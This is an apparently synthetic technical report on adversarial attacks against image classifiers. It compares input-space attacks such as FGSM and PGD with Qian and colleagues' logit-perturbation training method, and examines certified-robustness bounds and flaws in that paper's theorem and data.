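# Adversarial perturbations of a network's logits, compared with attacks on its input

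## What are logits, and what is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Researchers have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013, partly as a security problem and partly as a measure of how far networks fall short of human vision. The usual methods alter the input. Another approach instead alters the logits, the scores (one per class) that the network computes just before it outputs probabilities. Qian, Shao and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Speeding up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces* (2021) to shorten adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist adversarial examples by training on them. They called the altered score vectors endogenous adversarial examples.

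### From image to predicted class

A classifier receives an image as a vector x of numbers. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard test collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries. Programs commonly scale these entries to lie between 0 and 1. The network passes x through a series of layers, each computing a new vector from the previous one. The last hidden layer produces a feature vector h. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (Deshagouni, Akther and colleagues, 2026) describes a malware classifier built on ResNet-18, a common image network whose last hidden layer yields 512 features.

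A linear map turns the features into logits:

z = Wh + b

The matrix W holds one row of weights for each class and b holds one constant for each class, so every logit is a weighted sum of the features plus an offset. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For class k,

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit, because the softmax keeps the order of the scores. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define logits in just this way, as the inputs to the softmax, and the arrangement has lasted: *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) describes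 a linear layer followed by a softmax as standard practice.

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and trucks, and for one picture of a cat it computes the logits (5, 3, 0). Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 169.5, gives probabilities of about (0.876, 0.118, 0.006). The network correctly predicts "cat". The runner-up, the class with the largest logit apart from the correct one, is "dog". The logit gap d is the correct class's logit minus the runner-up's, here 5 − 3 = 2. A gap of 2 means that the network gives "cat" e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "dog".

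The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three scores, giving (15, 13, 10), multiplies every exponential by e¹⁰, which cancels in the division and leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) calls this shift "invisible to the softmax". A logit of 5 therefore can't be interpreted without the other scores. The word can mislead, since in statistics a logit is the logarithm of the odds. Deshagouni and colleagues point out that a network's logits are related to the log-odds but not equal to them. In the cat example, the log-odds of "cat" are ln(0.876/0.124), or about 1.95, while the logit is 5.

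### Two meanings of "penultimate layer"

Many papers call h the output of the penultimate layer, counting the linear map and the softmax together as the final layer. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) uses the phrase for the activations from which the network computes each logit, and Deshagouni and colleagues use it for their 512 features. *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) also groups the linear map and the softmax into a single "softmax layer".

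Qian and colleagues instead count the softmax as the last layer, so the output of their penultimate layer is the logit vector z. Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Attack Agnostic Statistical Method for Adversarial Detection*, also treat the softmax as the last layer, and they call the vector one step earlier "pre-logits". On CIFAR-10, the method in the 2021 paper by Qian and colleagues works on a vector of ten class scores and changes only two of them, the correct class's and the runner-up's. A reader who takes the paper's "penultimate layer" in the common sense will wrongly conclude that the method perturbs a vector of hundreds of features, and its phrase "latent space" can cause the same mistake. To avoid this ambiguity, the rest of this report uses "last hidden layer" for h and "logits" for z.

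### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". For a given image, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would make the network assign it to a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. They found such a change, barely visible, for every network they studied and every image they tried.

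In one comparison on pictures of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the network they were made for to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Some of the adversarial images also fooled networks trained separately, on other data or with a different design.

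The definition has changed little. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda and an altered copy that looks the same to a person but makes the network give a wrong answer. Take an image x with correct class y. The changed image x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if the network assigns it to a class other than y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The budget stands in for the requirement that the true class stay the same, because a small enough change to a picture of a cat leaves it a picture of a cat. Papers differ on whether the network must have classified the original x correctly. An attack on the cat picture must find a δ that lowers the logit gap from 2 to below zero.

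The size of a perturbation δ is most often measured with the L2 or L∞ norm. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, so an L∞ limit of ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The two norms allow quite different attacks. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture change by 8/255, which is a faint change, the L2 size of δ is about 1.74. An L2 limit of 1.74 would also allow an attacker to switch three values from fully off to fully on and leave the rest unchanged.

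Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, use L∞, as much recent work does, with budgets between 2/255 and 8/255. Qian and colleagues define an adversarial example with an L2 budget, but their CIFAR-10 training runs with the standard attacks use an L∞ budget, with ε = 16/255 limiting the change to each pixel value.

### What the attacker wants, can change and knows

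A budget is one part of a threat model, which states the conditions under which a defence is meant to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong class counts as success, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. If an image of a cat has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", a targeted attack toward "truck" has to overcome a difference of 5, while an untargeted attack can succeed by overcoming the difference of 2 between "cat" and "dog". For some systems, one kind of error matters most. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about the reverse.

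An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can alter and by how much. In research on adversarial examples, the attacker can typically change the input, within the budget. Carlini and colleagues note that an unrestricted attacker could also flip bits in the network's weights or cause faults in the data processing, but they don't expect defences against adversarial examples to cover such attacks. They also acknowledge that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use on the grounds that a network that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

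A white-box attacker has the complete network, including its weights, and can use it to compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access and may only be able to send inputs and read outputs, but can still mount a transfer attack by computing an adversarial example on a substitute network and trying it on the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) says that white-box evaluation has become the most common because it permits the strongest attacks. Another reason to prefer it is that a network that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the converse does not hold.

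### FGSM and PGD

The two standard input-space attacks use the loss L(θ, x, y), which training reduces by adjusting the network's weights θ. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the cat picture, it is −ln 0.876, or about 0.13. An attacker holds θ fixed and changes x to increase the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

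x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so each pixel value moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In practice, programs then clip the result to the valid range of pixel values, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The attack needs only one gradient, which backpropagation computes by working backwards through the network from the loss to the input.

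Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of such a crude step to the number of inputs. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have an average magnitude m, changing each input by ε, with the right signs, changes the score by εmn. The logit gap in a purely linear classifier is such a sum, so with 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 and ε = 8/255, it can change by about 4.8, more than twice the gap of the cat picture. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to show the same effect. On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

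FGSM trusts a single gradient across the whole budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

In this formula, xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π returns the image to the budget around the original x whenever a step takes it outside. For an L∞ budget, the projection clips the change in each pixel value to at most ε in either direction. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value that increases at every step reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would bring the total change to 10/255, so the projection sets it back to 8/255.

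Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the reference attack. They started it from many random points within the budget and found that the runs ended at different images with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiments support the conjecture but don't prove it. Published formulas for PGD vary slightly. Mądry and colleagues write the gradient at x, and You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, centre the projection on xₜ. In practice, PGD takes the gradient at the current image and projects onto the budget around the original one. Gao and colleagues also write the projection this way.

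### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula, which You and Lee still use in almost the same form:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E denotes the average over training images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. If the inner loss were small for every permitted δ, no attack within the budget could succeed. Actual results fall well short of that, and the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests.

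The inner step takes a lot of computation because the loss is a complicated function of the input with many local peaks, and in general nobody can compute its exact maximum. PGD approximates the maximum, but each of its steps requires a forward and a backward pass through the entire network. For every batch of images, seven-step PGD adds seven such passes to the one that ordinary training uses to update the weights. Qian and colleagues measured 17.37 minutes for training on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD, against 7.63 minutes with FGSM. On a 100-category selection from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, training took 53.45 hours with four-step PGD and 12.54 hours with FGSM.

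Training with FGSM saves time but risks "catastrophic overfitting", which You and Lee describe as a network learning to resist the single-step attack used in training while losing its resistance to PGD. Much of the work on faster adversarial training tries to avoid this failure while keeping to one step, so it still requires backpropagating a gradient to the pixels. Perturbing the logits does not. As You and Lee note, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the cat picture, this gradient is (−0.124, 0.118, 0.006), which can be found by subtraction as soon as the network has computed its output.

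## How is an adversarial example defined by changing the logits?

Qian and colleagues take the logits z that a network computes for an unaltered image x and add a vector Δ, which has one entry per class:

z′ = z + Δ

They call z′ an endogenous adversarial example (EAE) if it meets two conditions. First, its largest entry must belong to a class other than the correct class y, so that the softmax gives a wrong class the highest probability. Second, there must be some input x′ for which the network outputs the probabilities softmax(z′). "Endogenous" means "arising from within", which fits a change made inside the network. An EAE is a list of class scores, so nobody can look at it as a picture or feed it to the network as an input.

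### Misclassification and existence

Checking for misclassification only requires comparing the entries of z′. For the cat picture, whose original logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are (5, 3, 0), the vector (3.9, 4.1, 0) counts as misclassified because "dog" now has the largest score. Checking that a matching input exists is much harder, because it requires searching for an image that produces those logits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) distinguishes the logit gap, which indicates how small a disturbance of the output can flip the prediction, from the change that an earlier layer would need in order to produce a given change in the logits. The paper's definition of the earlier layer's change assumes that the later layers are invertible near the current values.

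Qian and colleagues compute a z′ that addresses misclassification, but they never construct x′. Instead, they select images with a small logit gap, reasoning that an attack on the input can probably turn such images into adversarial examples. Their method therefore produces a perturbed logit vector that may or may not be an EAE.

The logits of x′ only have to give the same softmax output as z′. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change that output, so an image with logits (13.9, 14.1, 10) would serve as the x′ for z′ = (3.9, 4.1, 0).

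More seriously, the definition sets no limit on the distance between x and x′. If Δ is the logits of any correctly classified dog picture minus those of the cat picture, then z′ has "dog" as its largest score and the dog picture produces it, so z′ meets the definition of an EAE of the cat picture. Qian and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because their description of the method requires the change to the input to stay within the perturbation budget, ‖x′ − x‖₂ < ε, as in their definition of an ordinary adversarial example. With that requirement, an EAE is the logit vector of an ordinary adversarial example, up to a constant added to all the scores.

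### The smallest change that removes the lead

For training, Qian and colleagues look for the smallest Δ that puts some other class ahead of the correct one:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂ subject to z_y + Δ_y < max over j ≠ y of (z_j + Δ_j)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit and Δ_y is the change to it. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss at z + Δ. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues also includes an attack in training, but that attack maximizes the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change, whereas the logit attack finds the smallest change that causes an error.

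Class j overtakes the correct class y when Δ_j − Δ_y exceeds z_y − z_j. The smallest Δ that achieves this is zero in every other entry, because changing those entries would make Δ longer without helping class j overtake y. The best choice for j is the runner-up, s, because its logit gap to the correct class, d = z_y − z_s, is the smallest.

It remains to divide the gap between the two logits. Suppose the correct logit falls by a and the runner-up's logit rises by b. The two meet when a + b = d, and the squared length of Δ is then

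a² + b² = (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2 = d²/2 + (a − b)²/2

The term d²/2 is fixed, so the length is smallest when a = b = d/2.

Qian and colleagues reach the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a standard device for minimising under a constraint. They form the function

Δ_y² + Δ_s² + λ(Δ_y − Δ_s + d)

and set its derivatives with respect to Δ_y and Δ_s to zero, which gives Δ_y = −λ/2 and Δ_s = λ/2. If λ were 0, neither logit would change and the correct class would keep its lead. The expression in brackets must therefore be zero, so λ = d. The solution is

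Δ_y = −d/2, Δ_s = +d/2, and Δ_j = 0 for every other class

Its L2 norm is √(d²/4 + d²/4) = d/√2, or about 0.71 times the gap.

This result is a special case of a formula in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which studied how far an input must move to change a classifier's prediction. If each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the shortest route is a perpendicular step to the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class ties with another. The length of the step is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their weight vectors. When the logits themselves are the input, each class's weight vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The difference between two such vectors always has length √2, so the step has length d/√2.

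Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, use a version that covers other norms. They divide the score difference by the size of the difference between the two scores' gradients, and they measure that size in the "dual" of the norm chosen for the change. The dual of L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) is L∞, the dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual. For changes to the input of a deep network, the formula is only an approximation, because it replaces the network with a linear one. For changes to the logits it is exact. The gradient difference is then a vector with one entry of +1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, and its dual norm supplies the divisor:

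| Norm used for Δ | Divisor | Smallest size of Δ | Cat picture (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | d | 2 |
| L2 | √2 | d/√2 | 1.41 |
| L∞ | 2 | d/2 | 1 |

Moving both logits d/2 toward each other attains all three minima. Under L2 this is the only solution, unless several classes share the runner-up's score. Under L1 any division of the gap is equally good, so lowering "cat" by 2 to get (3, 3, 0) has the same L1 norm as moving each score by 1.

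The two-entry solution works because the attacker accepts any wrong class. If the attacker specifically wants "truck", closing the gap of 5 between "cat" and "truck" in equal halves gives (2.5, 3, 2.5), which leaves "dog" with the largest score. The smallest L2 change that brings "truck" level with both rivals moves all three logits to their average, about 2.67. With more classes, a targeted change may have to lower several logits.

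The runner-up is always the nearest class in logit space, but not necessarily in input space, where the divisor in the *DeepFool* formula can vary from class to class. Suppose a linear classifier gives "cat" a logit 2 higher than "dog" and 5 higher than "truck", and the weight difference has length 1 for "cat" and "dog" but length 5 for "cat" and "truck". The boundary with "dog" is then at a distance of 2/1 = 2, while the boundary with "truck" is closer, at 5/5 = 1. Qian and colleagues only "speculate" that the runner-up's boundary is the closest one in input space.

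### A tie instead of an error

For the cat picture, d = 2 and the solution is Δ = (−1, +1, 0), which turns (5, 3, 0) into (4, 4, 0). The exponentials of the new logits are about 54.6, 54.6 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 110.2, gives probabilities of about (0.495, 0.495, 0.009). The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.13 to 0.70.

The result is a tie between "cat" and "dog", but the original problem required "cat" to score strictly lower than "dog". That problem has no smallest solution. The vector (3.99, 4.01, 0) meets the strict condition, but (3.999, 4.001, 0) meets it with a smaller change, and a still smaller change is always possible. Qian and colleagues therefore replace "<" with "≤", which makes the tie the smallest solution. They acknowledge that the perturbed vector may then not be an EAE. They consider this acceptable because the network has a 50% probability of choosing either of the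 top two classes, and because their training does not need every example to become an EAE.

The 50% figure is imprecise because software tends to break exact ties by a fixed rule rather than at random. If the rule is to take the first class in the list, and "cat" comes before "dog", the program will always classify (4, 4, 0) correctly.

Stopping at a tie is normal when the aim is to measure a distance. Elsayed and colleagues define the distance to a decision boundary as the smallest displacement that makes two scores equal. *MMA Training* (2018), which presents a form of adversarial training that tries to increase this distance, counts a change as successful once the largest wrong score at least equals the correct one. An attack that has to produce an error must go slightly further, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply their final perturbation by 1.02. The same factor would change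 the cat picture's logits to (3.98, 4.02, 0), with probabilities of about 0.486 for "cat" and 0.505 for "dog".

One could also add a fixed margin m to the gap before dividing it:

Δ_y = −(d + m)/2, Δ_s = +(d + m)/2

The runner-up then leads by exactly m, and the L2 norm of Δ grows to (d + m)/√2. With m = 1, the cat picture's logits become (3.5, 4.5, 0), the probability of "cat" falls to about 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.32. Any positive m, however small, guarantees misclassification, but this does not show that any input produces the changed logits.

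### The training algorithm

Qian and colleagues insert this shift into ordinary training. Their Algorithm 1 goes through the training set several times in small batches, and it treats each batch as follows:

1. The network computes the logits of every image in the batch with a forward pass.
2. For each image, the algorithm takes the largest logit as z_y and the second-largest as z_s.
3. It compares the gap z_y − z_s with a threshold γ.
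4. If the gap is below γ, it subtracts half the gap from the largest logit and adds half to the second-largest. Otherwise it leaves the logits alone.
5. It computes the loss of each resulting logit vector against the image's correct label and averages these losses over the batch.
6. It updates the weights by one step against the gradient of the average loss.

In the CIFAR-10 training runs, γ is 3.63, the average gap among test images that FGSM could turn into adversarial examples with a small budget. The cat picture's gap of 2 is below γ, so the algorithm shifts its logits to (4, 4, 0). An image with logits (9, 3, 0) has a gap of 6, which is above γ, so the algorithm does not shift its logits, and the image contributes its ordinary loss. On ImageNet, Qian and colleagues set γ to 2.0. They recommend values from 2 to 4 as a rule of thumb, for "most" data sets in one version of the paper and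 for "any" data set in another.

For each CIFAR-10 image, the extra work is finding the two largest of the ten logits and changing them. The algorithm needs one forward pass and one backward pass per batch, the same as ordinary training. The size of Δ depends on the logits, and so on the weights, but the published steps do not specify whether the gradient includes this dependence or is computed with Δ held constant. The two choices lead to different weight updates.

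The algorithm also fails when the network misclassifies an image, because it assumes that the largest logit belongs to the correct class. Qian and colleagues assume correct classification in their derivation, but the algorithm does not check for it. Suppose that the network computes (3, 5, 0) for another picture of a cat and so mistakes it for a dog. The algorithm treats 5 as the correct class's logit, finds a gap of 2 and shifts the vector to (4, 4, 0). This raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit. The loss falls from 2.13 to 0.70, although an attack should raise it, and the weight update corrects the mistake less strongly than ordinary training would.

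If the correct class is not among the top two, the shift again lowers the loss, though only slightly. For a picture of a truck with logits (5, 3, 0), the loss falls from 5.13 to 4.70.

Such cases are most common early in training. A ten-class network with random starting weights gets about nine in ten images wrong, and its logits usually lie close together, so most images fall below the threshold. The CIFAR-10 runs last only four passes through the training set, so the early phase is a substantial part of training. One version of the paper describes starting from pre-trained networks for ImageNet, which may reduce the problem there.

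The algorithm can be corrected using the labels it already needs to compute the loss. The gap d would then be the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, as *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* defines it and as *MMA Training* does with the opposite sign. The misclassified cat picture would have a gap of 3 − 5 = −2. This change alone is not enough, because −2 is also below γ, so the formula for Δ would still add 1 to "cat" and subtract 1 from "dog", giving (4, 4, 0) again. The algorithm would also have to shift the logits only when 0 < d < γ and leave misclassified images to ordinary training.

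## Does a perturbed logit vector correspond to a real input?

An attacker who can change only the input can produce only the logits that the network computes for permitted inputs. If f(x) is the network's logit vector for input x, then the reachable logits of x are all the vectors f(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) studies this set with an L∞ limit on δ and calls it the "adversarial polytope". An input-space attack can succeed only if the set contains a vector whose largest entry belongs to a wrong class.

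Reaching the particular vector z + Δ is harder than reaching some misclassified vector. For the cat picture, with logits (5, 3, 0) for "cat", "dog" and "truck", the logit attack produces (4, 4, 0). Suppose every permitted change that raises the "dog" score also raises the "truck" score. An attack on the pixels might then reach (4, 4.2, 1.5), which the network labels "dog". The cat picture would be a seed example, meaning a correctly classified input that the attack can turn into an adversarial example within its budget, but no picture within that budget would give (4, 4, 0) or that vector with a constant added to every logit.

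A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, and a classifier maps them to only ten logits, so some change to the pixels will often produce a desired change in the logits. The main question is how large the pixel change has to be.

### A minimum distance from the Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. If L is such a constant for the map from input to logits, measured in the L2 norm, then for every x and δ

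‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

The smallest logit change that removes a gap d has length d/√2, so no wrong class can draw level with the correct one unless

‖δ‖₂ ≥ d/(√2·L)

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this bound and uses it to certify individual images. If L = 10, no change shorter than about 0.14 can alter the predicted class of the cat picture, which has a gap of 2. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses the same ratio of gap to sensitivity, but its sensitivity constant only has to hold near the image.

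The bound rules out misclassified pictures closer than 0.14, but it does not guarantee that one exists at 0.14 or any greater distance. For example, a network that ignores its input and always outputs (5, 3, 0) satisfies the inequality for every positive L, and no change to the picture can close its gap. Real networks respond to their inputs, but L has to cover the steepest response anywhere, and the response around a given image may be much weaker.

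Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how far the bound falls short on a small, ordinarily trained convolutional network. They used a close variant of the formula that accounts for the last layer's weights. The median distance they could certify was 0.012, while the adversarial changes they found with *DeepFool* had a median length of 0.97, about 80 times as long. Most of the discrepancy came from L, which is hard to compute exactly. Their upper estimate of L was about 40 times the steepest slope they found. Even with slopes measured near each image, the changes *DeepFool* found were 1.82 times as long as the bound.

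To tighten the bound, they train the network on altered logits. Before computing the loss, they add √2·c·L to every logit except the correct one, where c is the input distance to be certified. With c = 0.1 and L = 10, the addition is 1.41 and the cat picture's logits become (5, 4.41, 1.41). "Cat" still leads, so no input change smaller than 0.1 can alter the prediction. This shift grows with L, the network's sensitivity to its input, whereas the shift that Qian and colleagues use depends only on the gap. The altered vector is a worst-case allowance, so the method does not require that any image produce it.

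Such training raised the median certified distance to 1.02. In a larger network for photographs of house numbers, it gave 55.11% accuracy against attacks of L2 size 0.5, compared with 20.98% for a network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained with ordinary weight decay. Accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 96.38% compared with 98.31%. Changing logits in training can therefore help defend against input attacks when the size of the change is based on how much an input change could alter the logits.

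### A linear estimate from the Jacobian

Gradients at the image give a closer estimate of the actual distance. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, apply the *DeepFool* formula to the logits and estimate the L2 distance to the nearest decision boundary as

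min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_j‖₂

The denominator is the rate at which the lead over class j shrinks when the input moves in the most effective direction. If that rate is 4 for "dog", the cat picture's lead of 2 disappears after the input moves a distance of about 0.5.

Jakubovitz and Giryes also show that this estimate is at least d/(√2·‖J‖_F), where ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives. The expression resembles the Lipschitz bound but guarantees less, because it uses the derivatives at x, which can change on the way to the boundary. In an undefended network for handwritten digits, the average ‖J‖_F was 0.14 at the original images and about 0.19 at images that *DeepFool* had perturbed. If the gap's gradient grows in the same way, the linear estimate will overstate the distance.

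The Jacobian J can also show roughly whether an allowed input change can produce a particular Δ. In the linear approximation, an input change δ produces Δ if Jδ = Δ. If the rows of J are linearly independent, a solution exists, and the shortest one has length at most ‖Δ‖₂/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of J. Roughly, σ is how far an input change of length 1 can move the logits in the direction where they are hardest to move. With σ = 0.1, a logit change of length 1.41 could require an input change of length 14.1, far beyond the usual limits. With σ = 100, an input change of length 0.0141 would be enough. However, computing J requires the backpropagation to the pixels that the logit method is meant to avoid.

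### Enclosing the reachable logits

Lipschitz constants and linear estimates only approximate the set of reachable logits, which usually has an irregular, non-convex shape for a network with several layers. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that finding the exact worst case over this set is NP-hard, and that complete methods can take exponential time.

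Wong and Kolter instead construct a larger, convex set that contains all the reachable logits. Their networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For each unit, the method first finds lower and upper limits, ℓ and u, on the unit's input when the picture changes within the budget. If both limits have the same sign, the unit behaves linearly and needs no approximation. If the limits lie on either side of zero, the method replaces the unit's bent line with the triangle that encloses it. If ℓ = −1 and u = 2, for example, an input of 0 produces an output of 0 in the real unit, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 2/3.

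After this replacement, finding the smallest possible lead of the correct class over another class is a linear program, which standard methods solve reliably. Wong and Kolter quickly compute a lower bound on this lead with a single modified backward pass. If the lead stays positive against every wrong class, no permitted input can change the prediction. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the failure may occur at a point that no picture produces. Wong and Kolter describe the same problem inside the network, where loose bounds let an attacker choose activations "that don't correspond to any actual input". On handwritten digits, training with this method produced a network with a proven error of less than 5.8% under any L∞ change smaller than 0.1.

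Interval bound propagation, a simpler method, carries a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network and produces a range for each logit. For the cat picture it might give 4 to 6 for "cat", 2 to 4.5 for "dog" and −1 to 1 for "truck". The worst combination puts "cat" at 4 and "dog" at 4.5, so the method can't certify the picture, although the network may never produce those two values together. The vector (4, 4, 0) also lies within the ranges but may not be reachable. If the range for "dog" ended at 3.5, below the lower limit for "cat", the calculation would prove that no permitted picture produces a tie between them. Enclosures can therefore prove that a logit vector is unreachable, but not that it is reachable.

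Current work still depends on such enclosures. Melis and colleagues combine interval bounds with training on real adversarial inputs and report that the leading methods for certified training mix the two in similar ways.

### The existence theorem

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest logit change may require an input change beyond the budget. They nevertheless offer a theorem on the existence of endogenous adversarial examples (EAEs). It assumes that x is a seed example and that x′ is an adversarial example of x within the budget. It concludes that there are an EAE z′ and a positive constant c such that

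‖z′ − z‖₂ ≤ c‖x′ − x‖₂

z′ exists by definition, because the logits of any adversarial example are an EAE. The inequality adds nothing for a single pair of pictures, since c can always be set to the ratio of the two distances. A single c that worked for all pictures near x would be more informative, but it would be a local Lipschitz constant, which ordinary networks have anyway.

Another problem is that the theorem limits the logit change that a small input change can cause, whereas the training method starts with a small logit change and needs a nearby picture that produces it. For the cat picture, Δ = (−1, +1, 0) has length 1.41. If c = 10, the inequality implies that any picture with the logits (4, 4, 0) is at least 0.141 away from the original. The inequality sets no upper limit on the distance, so the matching picture might be far outside the budget or not exist. The theorem's z′ also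 need not equal the algorithm's z + Δ, because an adversarial picture can have quite different logits.

The proof assumes that the latent space is itself a manifold inside the input space, an assumption that does not fit logits. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved space that looks flat at close range, such as the surface of a sphere. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space, which contains all possible pixel values. Qian and colleagues extend this idea from images to logits. But a CIFAR-10 logit vector is a list of ten scores that the network computes from an image, not an image itself. Many images can share the same ten scores, so a logit vector does not identify a single point in the input space.

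The proof replaces x and x′ with the nearest points on the assumed manifold, and z and z′ are the coordinates of those points. No step uses the network's weights to connect these coordinates to its actual logits, so the argument would be the same for a different network.

The proof also covers a case in which both pictures move to the same point. In this case, the proof gives z′ = z, and the inequality holds because its left side is zero. But z is correctly classified, so z′ cannot be an EAE, which contradicts the theorem's claim. The theorem therefore can't justify treating z + Δ as a stand-in for an adversarial picture.

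### Logit gaps of seed examples

In practice, Qian and colleagues rely on statistics instead. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an AlexNet on their own subset of ImageNet. They then attacked each correctly classified image with FGSM and compared the logit gaps of images where the attack succeeded with those of images where it failed.

| Data set | ε | Seed examples | Their mean gap | Other images | Their mean gap |
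|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 2,299 | 3.63 | 6,883 | 11.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 3,949 | 4.68 | 5,233 | 12.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 5,051 | 5.26 | 4,131 | 12.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 5,839 | 5.66 | 3,343 | 13.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 6,441 | 5.98 | 2,741 | 13.50 |
| ImageNet | 0.002 | 241 | 1.86 | 1,081 | 9.77 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 | 447 | 3.36 | 875 | 10.87 |
| ImageNet | 0.006 | 642 | 4.47 | 680 | 11.97 |
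| ImageNet | 0.008 | 779 | 5.17 | 543 | 12.87 |

The difference between the groups is large at every budget. On CIFAR-10, the share of seed examples rises from 25% at ε = 0.01 to 70% at ε = 0.05. Their mean gap also rises, because the larger budget lets FGSM overcome larger gaps. Within each of these networks, a small gap is a useful sign that FGSM will succeed.

The CIFAR-10 figures have a problem, though. The two groups add up to 9,182 images at every budget, which suggests they are the same images each time. Changing ε moves images between the groups but does not affect their original logits, so the average gap over all 9,182 should stay the same. However, weighting the published means by the counts gives an average that falls steadily from 9.79 at ε = 0.01 to 8.22 at ε = 0.05. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 8.33 at every budget, as it should. Either the CIFAR-10 rows come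 from different networks or image sets, or some of the numbers are wrong. The contrast between the groups is too large for this discrepancy to overturn, but the exact value of 3.63 is less reliable.

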